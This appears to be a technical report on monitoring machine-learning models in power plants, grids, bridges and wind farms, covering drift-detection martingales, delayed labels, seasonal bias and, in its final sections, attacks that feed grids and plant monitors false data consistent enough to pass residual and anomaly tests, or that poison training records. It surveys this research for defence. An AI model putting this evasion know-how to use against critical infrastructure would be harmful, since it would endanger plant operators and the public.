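Keeping the comparison group fixed would prevent contamination, but p-values that share a fixed group are not independent. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) calculates the exact probability of each new rank given the earlier ones and bets against those probabilities, so the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm still holds.

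### Changed inputs or rising error?

The score determines what kind of change a martingale detects. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red wines. A score based only on the distance to the training inputs raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Scores based on the signed residual took 55 to 156, depending on the model, and scores based on its absolute size took 88 to 720. Plants may therefore detect drift sooner if their scores keep the residual's sign.

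The distance score is fast, but it also reacts to changes that leave the model's accuracy intact. Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance *ε*. Their software raises an alarm when

lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + ε

The lower bound on the error rate holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit. Suppose a fault classifier's original error rate was at most 12.5%, and the engineer tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. The alarm then sounds only if there is strong evidence that the current rate exceeds 17.5%.

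If conditions keep drifting, the test tracks the average error rate since deployment, which can hide a recent rise. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time for two years and then 30% of the time, the average takes more than 14 months to pass 17.5%. Restarting the test shortens this delay, but again the guarantee on false alarms becomes an average time between them. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its restarted tests have a shorter expected delay when the rise in error is larger.

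*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales side by side. One monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the software starts reweighting the calibration data for the second martingale, which monitors the prediction errors.

| Input martingale | Error martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which reweighting can handle |
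| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

In tests by Prinster and colleagues, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms on medical-spending data with a harmless shift, while the weighted one did not. They also tested their method on harmful concept shifts in data about medical spending, bike hire and superconductors. It raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. With restarted versions of both, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three data sets.

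Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem by adding a missing assumption that, once the past values are known, their order carries no further information about the next one. They say that this doesn't affect their experiments, but in a plant the order usually does matter, because the latest readings help to predict the next.

A concept shift in a single turbine may mean that the turbine is failing, not that the model is out of date. If neighbouring turbines don't show the same shift, an engineer should inspect the turbine before concluding that the model is at fault.

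None of these studies tested its method on data from power plants, grids or waterworks. The closest applications are a telecommunications task and a test for anomalous flight behaviour that *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) describes. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer software for conformal martingales, so plant operators could test these martingales on their own records.

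### When fault labels arrive months late

Tests of the inputs and of a temperature model's error can start immediately, but testing a fault classifier requires inspections, and testing a forecast of remaining life requires waiting for failures. The shortest average delay in Prinster and colleagues' comparison was about 102 labelled observations, which would take about five years to collect in a fleet that resolves 20 such forecasts a year.

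*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows, on simulated mental-health data, how checks on a model's inputs and checks on its precision can both miss its decline. The input checks did not detect the decline. The precision check detected it soon after it began when labels were immediate, but never detected it within the simulation when labels arrived after realistic delays of months or years.

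Late labels don't invalidate a sequential test if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), the software should process labels in the order they arrive and set each bet before reading the next batch. In failure forecasts, however, the delay often depends on the outcome. If a model predicts whether pumps will survive 180 days, a pump that fails on day 20 is labeled that day, but a pump that survives isn't labeled until day 180, so the early labels are all failures. Waiting 180 days before counting any pump removes this bias but delays every alarm.

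Inspecting only machines that triggered an alarm causes another bias, because the engineer never learns about the faults the monitor missed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that when the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, the usual error estimate is invalid. The plant also needs to inspect some randomly chosen machines that did not trigger an alarm. If it inspects 20 and finds no faults, the fault rate among such machines could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

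Some methods estimate the missing labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with predicted ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to limit false alarms. But according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), performance estimates based on a model's own confidence are typically too optimistic after a concept shift.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct estimated labels with a few true ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

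error = estimated error on unlabelled cases + (true error − estimated error on labelled cases)

Suppose a classifier's error rate, calculated from estimated labels, is 4% on 1,000 uninspected machines and 6% on 50 inspected ones. The inspections show that the actual rate on those 50 is 10%, so the estimated labels understate it by 4 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 4% gives a corrected estimate of 8%. The limit on false alarms holds even if the estimated labels are poor, but the inspected machines must represent the whole group. If only machines with alarms were inspected, the limit would no longer be guaranteed.

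### Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing the model

If only the mix of familiar conditions has changed, the engineer may just need to reweight the calibration data. Otherwise, the main choices are to keep the model and recalibrate it with a new threshold or interval, retrain it, or withdraw it so that operators stop relying on its output.

| Choice | Evidence in its favour | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
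| Recalibrate | Residuals from confirmed healthy machines have shifted or widened by similar amounts in all conditions, and the model still separates healthy machines from faulty ones | Enough new healthy calibration data for the intended false-alarm rate |
| Retrain | Healthy residuals now vary with load or weather, or the model no longer separates healthy machines from faulty ones | Enough confirmed data from the new conditions for both training and calibration |
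| Withdraw | The error rate is too high for the output to be useful, or conditions are outside the recorded range and nobody can confirm that the machine is healthy | Other protection for the machine |

For example, a replacement thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high calls for recalibration, while a new coolant whose effect grows with load calls for retraining. Bar-Shalom and colleagues note that new classes, which in a plant could be new types of fault, may even require redesigning the model.

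Vovk and colleagues suggest choosing retraining data by running a martingale backwards from the most recent readings until it detects a change. The engineer can then train on the data after that point, once someone has confirmed that the machine was healthy.

They also propose two retraining schedules. The variable schedule retrains the model when the evidence reaches a threshold based on the model's intended lifespan. In simulations with a target of one million observations and no real change, a quarter of alarms came before 320,000 observations, which makes maintenance hard to plan. The fixed schedule sets a retraining date in advance and brings it forward only if there is strong evidence of a change. The chance of retraining early unnecessarily is at most 3%.

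Each new model needs a new bet, so the lifetime guarantee on false alarms starts again. A threshold of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over each model's lifetime, so ten successive models could have up to a 10% chance of at least one.

Suspending a model can require less evidence than retraining it, because a suspension is easy to reverse. For instance, operators could stop relying on the model's output and inspect the machine when the stake reaches 20, and consider retraining only when it reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

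## What do seasons do to forecasts and alarms?

Suppose an engineer fits a model of gearbox temperature in spring and leaves air temperature out of its inputs. Each 1 °C change in air temperature then shifts the residual by 0.3 °C. When the gearbox is healthy, spring residuals average zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The monitor raises an alarm when a residual exceeds 4.5 °C, and a certain fault adds 6 °C to the residual.

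| Air temperature | Average healthy residual | Healthy readings that raise an alarm | Faulty readings that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in spring | 0 °C | 0.1% | 84% |
| 15 °C warmer | +4.5 °C | 50% | almost all |
| 15 °C colder | −4.5 °C | almost none | 2% |

The same modelling error causes false alarms in summer and missed faults in winter. Operators will notice the false alarms within a day, but nothing draws their attention to the missed faults.

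Calibrating the limit on a full year of residuals stops the false alarms but makes the monitor miss the fault for much of the year. If air temperature swings evenly between the two extremes, the residuals' standard deviation over the year is about 3.5 °C, so a three-sigma limit is about 10.5 °C. With that limit, the monitor detects the fault in about half of summer readings, 0.1% of spring readings and almost no winter readings.

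Seasons also distort forecasts. As the air warms between April and July, the healthy gearbox's residual rises by 4.5 °C, or 1.5 °C a month. If the plant replaces gearboxes at a residual of 12 °C, a straight-line forecast made in July wrongly predicts a replacement in December. Between July and October, the cooling air offsets the rise in a gearbox whose wear adds 1.5 °C a month, so its residual stays flat and it looks stable.

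### Bridges in frost

Some of the clearest measurements of seasonal shift come from bridges. Engineers track a bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates after wind or traffic disturbs it. Damage makes a bridge less stiff, which lowers these frequencies. Frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so a 7% fall in frequency corresponds to a uniform stiffness loss of about 14%. But temperature also changes the stiffness.

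Engineers monitored the Z24 bridge in Switzerland for almost a year and then damaged it on purpose before its demolition, so the effects of temperature and damage can be compared directly. Air temperatures ranged from −9 °C to 36 °C. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect of temperature on the bridge's frequencies at about 30% and that of the damage at about 7%. These figures are rough, but even half the temperature effect would be about twice the effect of the damage. *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge* gives two possible causes of the temperature effect: temperature changes the stiffness of the bridge's material, and frozen soil holds its supports more firmly.

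Frost is a particular problem because the relation between temperature and frequency often bends at 0 °C. Suppose a bridge's frequency falls by 0.1% for each degree of warming above freezing but rises by 1% for each degree below it. At −9 °C, a straight line fitted to the warmer data predicts a rise of 0.9%, but the healthy bridge's frequency rises by 9%. If damage then lowers the frequency by 7 percentage points, the reading is still above the prediction, so an alarm for low frequencies doesn't go off.

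*Damage identification for bridges using machine learning* (2024) covers the KW51 railway bridge, a 115-metre steel arch near Leuven in Belgium. Environmental conditions changed the bridge's measured frequencies by 3% on average and 6.7% at most. The examples of damage came from a computer model, while 39 of the 40 examples of the intact bridge were measurements. A classifier trained on such data may partly learn to tell simulations from measurements.

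KW51 also underwent a real change, a retrofit from May to September 2019. Monitoring ran from October 2018 to mid-January 2020, so the only summer in the record falls within the works. The data from before the retrofit cover autumn, winter and most of spring, while the data from after it cover only autumn and early winter. Comparing the averages of these two periods would therefore mix the effect of the retrofit with that of the weather. Comparing October to mid-January with the same months a year later is fairer, although two winters can still differ.

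Seasons can even remove the quantity that an engineer wants to track. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) found that one of the bridge's lengthwise vibration modes disappeared because the deck expanded in warm weather. Subtracting a temperature effect can't restore that mode's frequency.

### Removing the season without removing the damage

*Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) distinguishes corrections that use measured weather from those that use only the structure's own response. In temperature regression, which belongs to the first group, the engineer fits the structure's natural frequency as a function of temperature, if necessary with separate lines above and below freezing, and monitors the residual.

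Regressing frequency on temperature can hide damage that grows as the seasons change. Suppose warming from January to July lowers a bridge's frequency by 2%, and a crack lowers it by another 2% over the same months. A model trained on those months attributes the whole 4% to temperature, so the July residual is zero. If the crack then stops growing, the residual reaches −1% in October and the full −2% only in the following January, six months after the training period ends.

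The usual regression also corrects only the average. In *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*, Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026) found that the correlations between eight of KW51's frequencies change with the weather too. These correlations were highest in frost with high humidity and lowest in warm, dry conditions.

This affects any alarm that uses the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the residual at one frequency is 1.5 standard deviations above zero and the residual at another is 1.5 below. The squared distance is 6.4 if their correlation is 0.3, which is below the 1% limit of 9.2, but 45 if their correlation is 0.9. A monitor calibrated in frost could therefore raise an alarm over a harmless summer reading, and one calibrated in summer could miss a very unusual reading in frost.

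Neumann and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix for each combination of temperature and humidity *z*:

Σ(z) = Σᵢ K(‖zᵢ − z‖) · yᵢyᵢᵀ / Σᵢ K(‖zᵢ − z‖)

Here *yᵢ* contains the corrected frequencies at time *i*, each divided by its standard deviation, and *K* gives more weight to observations made in similar weather. The researchers compared this estimate with a random forest, which splits the observations into weather groups with different covariances. In 50 simulated runs, the weighted estimate was more accurate, but its error grew as they added weather variables, while the forest's error hardly changed. On KW51, both methods had few data from temperatures below freezing, where the correlations were highest. The researchers haven't yet tested whether these estimates improve damage detection.

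Principal component analysis can correct for weather without temperature measurements. If weather causes most of the variation, the first component mainly describes the weather, so the engineer removes it and monitors what remains. But this can also hide damage. Suppose warm weather lowers all four monitored frequencies of a bridge by the same percentage. Removing that shared pattern subtracts the average change from each frequency. If damage lowers three frequencies by 1% and the fourth by 2%, the average fall is 1.25%, so after the correction the first three seem to have risen by 0.25% and the fourth to have fallen by 0.75%. If damage lowers all four by the same percentage, the correction removes its effect completely.

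Cointegration is a way to find a combination of signals that stays steady even though each signal drifts. If one degree of warming lowers the first frequency by 0.02 Hz and the second by 0.05 Hz, then five times the first minus twice the second doesn't change with temperature. Damage that lowers only the first frequency by 0.04 Hz shifts the combination by 0.2 Hz. But if the damage also lowers the second by 0.1 Hz, the shift is zero, because the damage lowers the two frequencies in the same ratio as warming does.

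In *A topological analysis of cointegrated data*, Gowdridge, Cross and colleagues (2022) applied cointegration to the first four frequencies of the Z24 bridge. They note that the second frequency responds nonlinearly to temperature. A fixed linear combination of the frequencies can't fully cancel that nonlinearity unless the others curve in proportion.

Engineers may be able to avoid correcting for temperature by measuring something it barely affects. *Investigating the influence of damage and frost on the strain mode shapes* describes a steel railway bridge with 80 strain sensors. Temperature clearly affected most of the bridge's natural frequencies, especially in frost, but hardly changed its strain mode shapes, which describe how strain is distributed along the bridge as it vibrates. In a computer model, a local loss of stiffness clearly changed the strain at that location. This approach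 requires many more sensors than tracking frequencies does, and the evidence that it can detect damage comes from the model.

### How long a record does a turbine need?

Wind-farm engineers often want at least a year of training data. *Condition Monitoring Of Wind Turbines and Extraction Of Healthy Training Data* (Chesterman, Verstraeten and colleagues) explains that advanced models need this much to keep their sensitivity from depending on the season. In the spring gearbox example, adding air temperature as an input would help, but a model trained on three months of spring data would still have to extrapolate to January.

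Chesterman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by subtracting the fleet's typical bearing temperature from each turbine's and looking for lasting changes in the daily average of the difference. In more than nine years of data from one wind farm, their method flagged most of 82 generator-bearing replacements months in advance. But this doesn't show how often it also flagged healthy bearings.

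The method also adjusts for differences between the turbine and the fleet in power, rotor speed and the temperature of the nacelle (the housing that holds the generator). A failing bearing could warm the nacelle, and the adjustment would then subtract part of the fault's signal.

A longer record covers more weather but also more repairs, sensor changes and wear. Buchberg and Nielsen (2025), in *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, point out that software updates can change a healthy turbine's behaviour too. They had earlier found that the choice of training year was critical for a stable model. Using new models with wind speed and air temperature as inputs, they found declining performance in 24 of 35 turbines, an improvement in seven and no significant change in four.

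Data cleaning shortens the record as well. Buchberg and Nielsen's filters kept an average of 31% of each wind farm's data. At that rate, a year of data leaves less than four months of usable readings. If the filters reject more readings in icy weather, the remaining data could include almost none from winter.

An engineer can get some of the benefit of both a long record and retraining after repairs by estimating the effect of air temperature from several years of data and resetting only the model's average level after each repair. This works if the repair shifts the equipment's temperature by the same amount in all weather.

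### A floating turbine with no visible seasonal bias

One study suggests that a model trained on less than a year of data can stay accurate in a new season. Stadtmann and Rasheed (2024), in *Diagnostic Digital Twin for Anomaly Detection in Floating Offshore Wind Energy*, used one year of data from Zefyros, a Norwegian research turbine. They trained small neural networks on 60% of the record to predict six component temperatures and tested them on the other 40%. The two parts covered different seasons, but the average errors were similar, except during shutdowns and the reheating that followed, and the researchers saw no seasonal bias.

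Stadtmann and Rasheed don't give separate errors for each season. The networks received air temperature and rotor speed, which probably helped, but each network also received the measured value of the temperature it had to predict. Stadtmann and Rasheed argue that the networks don't simply copy this value, but in their analysis it influenced the output more than any other input. A network that partly copies the measured temperature will have small residuals in every season, but also smaller residuals during a fault.

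The alarm limit was 1.2 times the largest squared error in fault-free operation, or about 10% above the largest error in degrees, so a modest seasonal bias could go unnoticed as long as no reading exceeded the limit. The networks raised no false alarms and flagged one fault, a rise in generator temperature 7.8 hours before the turbine stopped for 4.2 days. With one turbine, one year and one fault, the study can't show how often the method would work in another winter.

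### Weather data in winter

Rahman's (2026) master's thesis, *Architecture-Level Fusion of SCADA and ERA5 Reanalysis Data*, tested how well neural networks detect wind-turbine faults in winter, using records from CARE, a public benchmark. A network that used only turbine data found 95% of the faulty cases from December to February, but about 35% of its alarms were false. Rahman then added wind and turbulence data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to two networks. One received all the inputs together, while the other processed the weather data separately and learned how much weight to give it.

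The last two columns below convert the thesis's precision and recall into counts.

| Inputs | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 1,000 faulty cases | Missed faults per 1,000 faulty cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine data only | 0.65 | 0.95 | 518 | 50 |
| Weather mixed with turbine data | 0.81 | 0.82 | 190 | 175 |
| Weather processed separately | 0.80 | 0.92 | 232 | 77 |

Processing the weather separately cut false alarms by 55% but raised the number of missed faults by about half. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a needless boat trip in January costs compared with a missed fault. A stricter alarm threshold on the original network would also reduce false alarms and increase missed faults, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the weather data. Precision would be lower at a wind farm where faults are rarer than in the test set.

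### When demand and weather change together

Demand for power and water changes with the seasons, and so does the load on the equipment that supplies them. A model can confuse the effect of load with the effect of air temperature. Suppose a transformer's oil temperature equals the air temperature plus 50 °C times the square of its load. In winter, the air is at −10 °C and electric heating brings the load to 90%. In summer, the air is at 30 °C and the load is 60%. The oil is then at 30.5 °C in winter and 48 °C in summer, although the load is higher in winter.

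A model whose only input is load will learn that higher load goes with cooler oil. If new air conditioners push the load to 90% on a 30 °C day, the model predicts an oil temperature of 30.5 °C, but healthy oil reaches 70.5 °C. The 40 °C residual triggers a false alarm.

Giving the model both load and air temperature helps only if it has learned their separate effects. A load of 90% and an air temperature of 30 °C have each occurred before, but not together, so range checks on each input won't detect the problem.

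### Seasons, records and trends

Ordinary winters recur, so after a few years a plant has enough data to calibrate its model for them. But the calibration data contain nothing like a record cold spell, so the model has to extrapolate during one.

Records are common when the training data are short. If winters are exchangeable and a model has trained on *n* of them, the chance that at least one of the next *m* winters is colder than all of those is

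P(new record) = m / (n + m)

After a model has trained on one year of data, the next winter has a 50% chance of setting a record relative to that data, and there is a 91% chance that at least one of the next ten winters will. With ten winters in the training data, the chance for the next one falls to 9%. A year of data therefore covers every season but not the full range of weather that the turbine will be exposed to during its life.

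A record cold spell may trigger out-of-distribution alarms on every turbine in a wind farm at the same time. Extreme cold can also cause real faults in many turbines at once, for example through icing, so operators shouldn't dismiss a shared alarm as a harmless effect of the weather.

A climate trend is slow compared with the seasons. If the air at a site warms by 0.03 °C a year, the spring gearbox's residual drifts by about 0.2 °C in 25 years, but it swings by 9 °C between its summer and winter extremes. The trend matters more through its effect on extremes, because it makes new heat records more likely, and new cold records less likely, than the formula suggests. It also matters for structures that stand for many decades. A slow fall in a bridge's frequencies could come from warming or from a gradual loss of stiffness, and unlike a seasonal change, neither reverses after six months. Engineers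 can use measured temperatures to tell the two causes apart only while the relation between temperature and frequency stays the same.

### Holding out whole seasons

A random split of the data can make a seasonal model look much better than it is. A test reading from 10:10 on a freezing morning will often have neighbours from 10:00 and 10:20 in the training set, so the model has already seen that cold spell. A convincing test keeps whole seasons apart over several years:

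1. The engineer trains and calibrates the model on everything before a given season, fixes the threshold, and tests it on that whole season. The engineer repeats this for each later season in the record.
2. In a second test, the engineer leaves every winter out of training and calibration and tests the model on those winters. This measures how it behaves in conditions it has never seen.
3. For each season separately, the engineer reports false alarms per healthy machine per month, missed faults, and the coverage of any forecast intervals.
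4. Because few faults occur in any one winter, the engineer also adds artificial faults of known size to healthy winter readings. Real faults may look different, so these can only supplement the recorded ones.

The number of winters limits what such a test can prove. If a monitor stays within its stated false-alarm rate in all three winters tested, and winters are independent, the chance that it exceeds that rate in a given winter could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Adding sites with different weather helps more than adding turbines from the same farm, which hardly helps because they share the weather.

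The two bridge records and the Zefyros record are too short for this. Buchberg and Nielsen's data start in 2015 or 2017 and run to 2024, but they have no event logs, so an engineer couldn't easily tell a false alarm from a real fault. The wind farm that Chesterman and colleagues studied has a long record and known replacement dates. With the first year reserved for training, it could provide about eight winter tests, and eight successes in a row would lower the limit from 63% to 31%.

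## What can deliberate manipulation of the data do?

A cold spell changes sensor readings the same way whatever monitor a plant uses, but an attacker can choose changes that the plant's monitor will miss. Suppose a monitor detects 98% of the faults in a test set. A new fault that resembles the tested ones has a 98% chance of being detected. But an attacker who learns what the other 2% look like can imitate one of them every time, and the detection rate for those attacks is then zero.

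Exchangeability fails when an attacker picks a reading after studying the threshold, because the reading's score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere among the calibration scores. Reweighting doesn't fix this, because the attacker can at any time change how often each condition occurs.

Some attackers want to hide a fault, or an attack on the equipment, by making the readings look healthy. Others want to cause needless alarms. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, note that a flood of junk data can cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the system off. Yuan and Zhang warn that false alarms can lead to unnecessary shutdowns. An attacker can also corrupt the records that engineers use for training or recalibration, so that the monitor later accepts abnormal readings as normal.

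### Why consistent false data pass a residual test

A grid's control centre can't measure everything directly, so its software estimates the state of the grid (the voltages throughout the network) from many meter readings. It finds the state that fits the readings best and then checks how much disagreement is left:

J = Σᵢ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here *zᵢ* is the reading of meter *i*, *ẑᵢ* is the value that the estimated state implies for that meter, and *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of its noise. A broken meter's readings are usually inconsistent with the others, so *J* rises above its limit and the software raises an alarm.

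In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that false data can pass this test, because it checks only whether the readings agree with one another under the grid's equations. If the false readings together describe a different but physically possible state, the software estimates that state instead, and *J* stays as small as before. The 2009 proof used a simplified, linear model of the grid. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that tests using the full alternating-current equations can fail in the same way. Xiao and Weng call for defences that go beyond checking measurements for consistency.

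Calibrated confidence isn't evidence that the data is genuine either. Suppose a monitor gives a 1% probability of failure to pumps with readings typical of a healthy pump, and about 1% of such pumps failed in past data. If an attacker replaces a failing pump's readings with these, the monitor gives that pump 1% too. That probability is right for the readings it received but wrong for the failing pump. Epistemic uncertainty also stays low because the readings resemble the training data.

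### How much access do the tests assume?

An attacker generally has to know the grid's layout and electrical properties to make false data consistent. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, call full, up-to-date knowledge of the layout the strongest assumption about an attacker. The assumption is standard in this research, although such knowledge is hard to get in practice.

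*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studies attackers who lack this knowledge but have the grid's past measurements, and train a neural network on them to generate false ones. These attackers can also replace the data on its way to the control centre, which requires a lot of access. In simulations of two grids, the usual test detected 1% to 5% of the false data, about the same as its false-alarm rate on genuine data. Detectors trained on the older kind of false data had an F1 of at least 0.96 on that kind, but only 0 to 0.69 on the new kind.

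Some results assume more control than an attacker could have. Hoque and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise five kinds of attack from network traffic and electrical measurements. Its average F1 was 0.96 when they shuffled the data and 0.88 when they tested it on later data. It fell to 0.67 under one manipulation and 0.34 under a stronger one. Both manipulations changed the classifier's calculated inputs directly, and the researchers say nobody could realistically produce such changes on a grid.

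Physical laws make the attacker's task harder. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) states that the small changes that fool image classifiers rarely fool grid detectors, and that larger changes increase the residuals. Researchers have still designed manipulations that pass both the AI detector and the residual test.

The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid, which Hoque and colleagues cite, showed that intruders can reach real control systems and cause large-scale power cuts. The attacks aren't evidence that anyone has fooled a machine-learning monitor with manipulated data that was carefully kept consistent. But Kloft and Laskov argue that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret, so a plant should test its monitor against someone who knows how it works.

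### Do out-of-distribution alarms catch manipulated data?

An out-of-distribution alarm catches manipulated data only if they look unfamiliar, and an attacker who wants to hide something will try to make them look familiar. Liu, Wu and Liu tested several detectors on the residuals of their two simulated grids:

| Check | False data detected | Honest data flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test (*J* too high) | 1–5% | about 4.5% |
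| Isolation forest | at most 0.5% | about 5% |
| One-class support vector machine or autoencoder | at most 6% | about 5% |
| Two-sided test (*J* too high or too low) | 89–99% | about 4% |

The standard novelty detectors did no better than chance because they flag data far from the normal range, and these false data were too close to the centre of that range. A neural network trained to reproduce past measurements learns the predictable part and tends to leave out the random noise of real meters. On the larger grid, the median *J* was 355 for genuine data and between 8 and 16 for false data. The two-sided test therefore also raises an alarm when the readings agree too well.

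This test needs little extra computation because it uses a number that the control centre already calculates, and it needs no examples of attacks. But its false-alarm rate of about 4% would mean about four false alarms a day, even if the centre made only one estimate every 15 minutes. When the researchers changed the simulated noise from a normal distribution to other types, the detection rate fell to between 70% and 88%. They did not test attackers who know about the two-sided test and adapt to it.

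Slow manipulation is harder to detect, for the same reason that an adaptive threshold can absorb a slow fault. Hoque and colleagues compared two detection methods on simulated grids, both with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. One predicts each estimated value from its recent trend and accumulates the prediction errors, but the trend adjusts to a slow change. The other uses principal component analysis to measure how far the values are from their normal combinations, however slowly they change. On the larger grid, the second method detected every case until the change became very slow. At a still slower rate, it detected 48% of cases, compared with 14% for the trend method. It can miss false data that follow the normal combinations, and it may raise a false alarm when the grid enters a harmless new operating regime.

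A detector also has to examine the data that the attacker changed. Hoque and colleagues found that, on real substation traffic, a monitor of network activity caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the reported values. A changed value doesn't appear in a message's header, so a detector that reads only headers can't find it.

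### Sensors that an attacker can't change

With authentication, each message carries a code that only a device with the right secret key can produce, so the control centre can tell whether anyone has altered the reading on the way. This works only while the keys stay secret, and it doesn't detect a reading that was already false when the device created the code. A thermometer that someone has moved, or a hacked controller, can send a false reading with a valid code. Authentication also requires compatible equipment and a way to manage the keys, which can be expensive in a plant with old devices.

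An independent sensor limits how far a false reading can be from the truth. Suppose a bearing has a second thermometer with its own wiring and controller, and an alarm goes off when the two readings differ by more than 2.1 °C. An attacker who controls only the first thermometer can't move its reading further than that from the second without setting off the alarm. If both thermometers use the same controller, an intruder in that controller can change both readings.

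For operators who can't protect every sensor, *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014), an older review, describes methods for selecting which grid meters to protect, though for the simplified linear model. If the protected meters are enough to determine the state of the grid by themselves, any false state will conflict with at least one of their readings. Protecting that many meters is expensive. The larger of Liu, Wu and Liu's test grids has 235 unknown quantities and 591 measurements, so operators would have to protect at least 235 measurements, or about 40%.

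Physical balance checks make a small number of protected sensors more useful. If a water tank's inflow and volume measurements are trustworthy, an attacker who controls only the outlet meter can't falsify its reading by more than the combined measurement error without failing the check. An attacker who controls all three measurements can choose false readings that pass it.

### Robust conformal prediction

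Ordinary conformal prediction can lose its coverage when someone changes the inputs even slightly. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with showing this in 2022 and proposing a robust version based on randomised smoothing.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input before the model processes it. For a classifier, the software typically repeats this many times and takes the most frequent answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this gives a guarantee for every input within a certain distance of the original, whatever the classifier. A small change in the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy versions, so it can't change the average result by much.

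Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, apply this to coverage. If the calibration and new inputs all receive normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*, and an attacker can move an input by at most a distance *r*, then

coverage under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Applied to a fault alarm with *α* = 1%, the same formula limits how many false alarms an attacker can cause by changing healthy readings:

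| r/σ | Highest possible false-alarm rate | *α* needed to keep it at 1% | Calibration scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.24% | about 420 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.044% | about 2,300 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.0008% | about 130,000 |

A lower *α* makes the monitor miss more faults. Stronger noise reduces *r*/*σ* but makes small faults harder to detect. To allow for a 5 °C change in one thermometer at *r*/*σ* = 1, the software has to add noise with a standard deviation of 5 °C to every thermometer's reading.

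The distance combines the changes in all the inputs. With *r* = 1 °C, the guarantee covers a change of 1 °C in one thermometer or 0.1 °C in each of 100. An intruder who can replace all of a plant's readings can easily exceed that limit, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

Limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a disguised fault. A diagnostic model that lists every condition it can't rule out offers more protection, because robust coverage keeps the true condition on most lists even after a bounded change to the data. But coverage is an average over all machines, and nearly all of them are healthy, so the lists for faulty machines could still often omit the fault. To guarantee coverage for each type of fault, the engineer would have to calibrate each type separately, and few plants have enough examples for that.

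Zargarbashi and colleagues' method needs only one noisy run per input, while a comparable earlier method needs 70 to 110 to produce lists of similar length. The newer method's guarantee holds on average over the random noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed. The software should therefore draw new noise for every reading and keep it secret. The main tests used images, so a plant would still have to measure how many faults the added noise hides.

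Another defence is adversarial training, in which the model also learns from manipulated examples. In Hoque and colleagues' tests, adversarial training and smoothing each restored only part of the lost performance. Adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee protection against manipulations that differ from the training examples.

### Protecting the training data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured what happens when records of attacks end up in training data that should contain only normal operation. They used data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, and assumed that an attacker could change the training records but not the data used to set the threshold or run the final test. The last column gives each detector's worst result across 12 test conditions.

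| Detector | Attack readings missed, clean training data | F1, clean training data | F1, contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

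The detectors that did best with clean training data lost the most accuracy when attack records were mixed into it. With one attack record for every 100 normal ones, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 fell to 0.34. With more attack records, it fell slightly below 0.22, which is the F1 of a program that raises an alarm on every reading, given that about 12% of the readings came from attacks. The isolation forest's results barely changed, but it missed 42% of attack readings even with clean training data.

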